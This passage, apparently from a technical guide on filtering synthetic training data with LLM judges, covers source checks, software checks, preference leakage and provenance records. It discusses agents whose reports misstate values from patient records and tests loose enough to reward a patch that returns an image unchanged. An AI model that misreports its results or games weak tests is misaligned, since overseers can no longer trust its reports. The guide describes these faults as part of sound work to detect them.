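Judges who saw only the final answer did no better than chance. They did much better when they also saw the data from the patient records, because they could compare the agent's report with it. Adding the agent's reasoning made misreported values harder to catch, perhaps because the reasoning made them seem justified. A reviewer still has to check any reasoning that the student will train on, so a developer could run two reviews, one to check the result against the evidence and one to look for bad habits in the reasoning.

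A source passage helps less when the reviewer uses it poorly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested their source check on 3,507 chatbot replies with known labels. When the 35-billion-parameter judge rated only general quality, without seeing a source, 27.2% of the replies it accepted were faithful to the source. The share was 56.6% when the judge had a passage found by search and 58.8% when it had the exact passage. Scoring the replies against a checklist raised the share to 69.5%.

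Software should make comparisons that don't need judgment. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a program and two LLM judges checked research claims against the same recorded results. The program caught all 553 planted faults, while the judges caught 61.8% and 57.7%, even though one had a calculator. In Ghafouri's test, a rule-based checker caught 71% of the faults, a majority vote of judges caught 87%, and the two methods together caught 97%.

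The reviewer can also produce new evidence. *Arctic-SWE* reviewed 17,861 programming tasks, each with a description of a bug, a correct fix and a set of tests. In every task, the tests failed on the original code and passed on the fix. The judge, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, had access to all of this and could run code. It wrote plausible but wrong patches, then scored them with the program that would later reward the student. If one got full marks, the tests were too loose. It also wrote correct patches that differed from the reference fix, and if one failed, the tests were too strict.

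One task required a function that inverts black-and-white images. Its only test called the function without checking the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged received full marks.

The 30.0% rejection rate given earlier covers only tasks with loose tests. The judge rejected another 17.6% of tasks because their tests were too strict. It rejected others mostly because the tests missed the point of the task or the reference fix was incomplete. It kept 7,500 tasks (42.0%), including 1,233 with rewritten descriptions. More of the tests may be too loose, since a wrong patch that passes may exist even if none was found.

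The team then used reinforcement learning to train one student on the 7,500 accepted tasks and another on 7,500 tasks, nearly all rejected by the judge, from the same sources. The first student did better on SWE-bench Verified at all five checkpoints. This is good evidence that the verdicts were meaningful, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit of filtering, because an unfiltered set would also have contained many accepted tasks.

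A second experiment isolates the effect of the tests. The team had a model strengthen the loose tests, then trained two students on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stronger ones. The student trained with the stronger tests scored higher at every checkpoint. It reached 59.1 after 200 steps, while the other never got above 55.5 in 350 steps. The stronger tests also let the team use tasks that the filter would have discarded.

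### Choosing a judge for the trained student

A developer may use an LLM judge to compare trained students and check whether review helped. The judge can be biased if it is related to the model that shaped the students' data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained students on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then used the same models as judges. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student in 62% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge, but in 38% when Gemini is. GPT-4o's figure is 24% above the 50% average of the two. The *preference leakage score* is the average of the two judges' excesses, each calculated for the judge's own student.

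For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini, but close to zero with GPT-4o and Llama. The score fell to 8.9% when the judges were different models from the same series as the generators, and to 2.8% when they came from older series. The judges couldn't recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier could identify a student's generator 82.4% of the time. In a later test with a newer Gemini model, rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

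These models are old, and in most of the tests the related model had written the training data. In the test closest to review, each model only chose the better of two responses, and the student trained on those choices. The score in that test was 5.2%. Selection alone therefore passed on some of the judge's preferences, as in the experiments on hidden traits, but much less than training on model-written answers did.

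The final judge should be unrelated to both the generator and the reviewer. Otherwise, the developer may mistake preferences the models share for better data. In AlpaGasus, for example, one OpenAI model chose the examples and another judged the models trained on them, so the human raters' preference is the stronger evidence. Li and colleagues found the least bias on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, so tests with known answers are also a good choice.

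### Reading accepted examples and revising the criteria

Tests with known faults can't reveal a problem that nobody has thought of. To find those, people have to read what the reviewer accepts. Reading everything takes too long, so a practical approach is to work in rounds:

1. Write detailed quality criteria and generate a batch.
2. Have the reviewer rate the batch by the criteria and drop the bad examples.
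3. Read a sample of the accepted examples and note what is still wrong with them.
4. Revise the criteria and generate the next batch.

Automatic checks cannot replace reading the data. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a dataset in which a length limit had cut off one generator's texts. This created a false effect in the results. Four further checks, including a larger sample and a replication, made the effect look more convincing, but manual inspection exposed the fault.

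The reviewer's reasons are also worth reading. Ghafouri examined 40 cases in which the judge wrongly passed a misreported value. In nine, the judge identified a contradiction between the value and the patient's record but still called the run safe. Adding a criterion to reject any run with such a contradiction might fix this. In Ghafouri's tests, however, changing the instructions shifted φ − ψ by at most 0.10, while adding the data from the patient records raised it by 0.39. If a new criterion doesn't help, the reviewer may lack the evidence to apply it.

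Each revision needs a test on fresh examples, because criteria written to catch the last batch's faults will do well on that batch. Venkat and Anjali found that their scoring rule often withheld answers because of unsupported side remarks, although those answers were right about as often as the rest. They revised the rule and finalized it before generating answers to a second set of questions. On that set, the old rule withheld 49.0% of correct answers and the new one withheld 8.8%. The new rule also withheld fewer wrong answers (35.6% instead of 54.8%), but ψ/φ, the share of wrong answers let through divided by the share of correct answers let through, fell from 0.89 to 0.71. The new rule therefore let through more answers, and a larger share of them were correct. These figures depend on a model's labels, which people had checked for only ten answers.

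### Records for each merged example

Some faults come to light only after the data are in use, and the developer then has to find every affected example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attach a record to each example when the generator writes it. The record links the example to its source passage, and later stages can add to it but not overwrite it. For the problems described so far, a useful record would contain:

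- an identifier for the example, its category, and the exact version of any source text
- the generator's name and version, its full prompt (including any system prompt) and its sampling settings
- the number of attempts, and any earlier draft that the pipeline repaired or paraphrased
- the results of the software checks, with the version of each test
- the reviewer's name and version, the version of the criteria, what evidence it saw, and its verdict, score and reason
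- any human label, with the probability that the audit would select that example
- the dataset versions and training runs that included the example

If the legislature amends section 857, the developer can find every answer that relies on the old text. If a generator turns out to have a hidden trait, the developer can remove everything it wrote, including paraphrases by other models. A developer that keeps rejected candidates and their records can review them again under better criteria. Deleting an example doesn't change a student that has already trained on it, so the developer can use the list of training runs to identify which models to retest or retrain.
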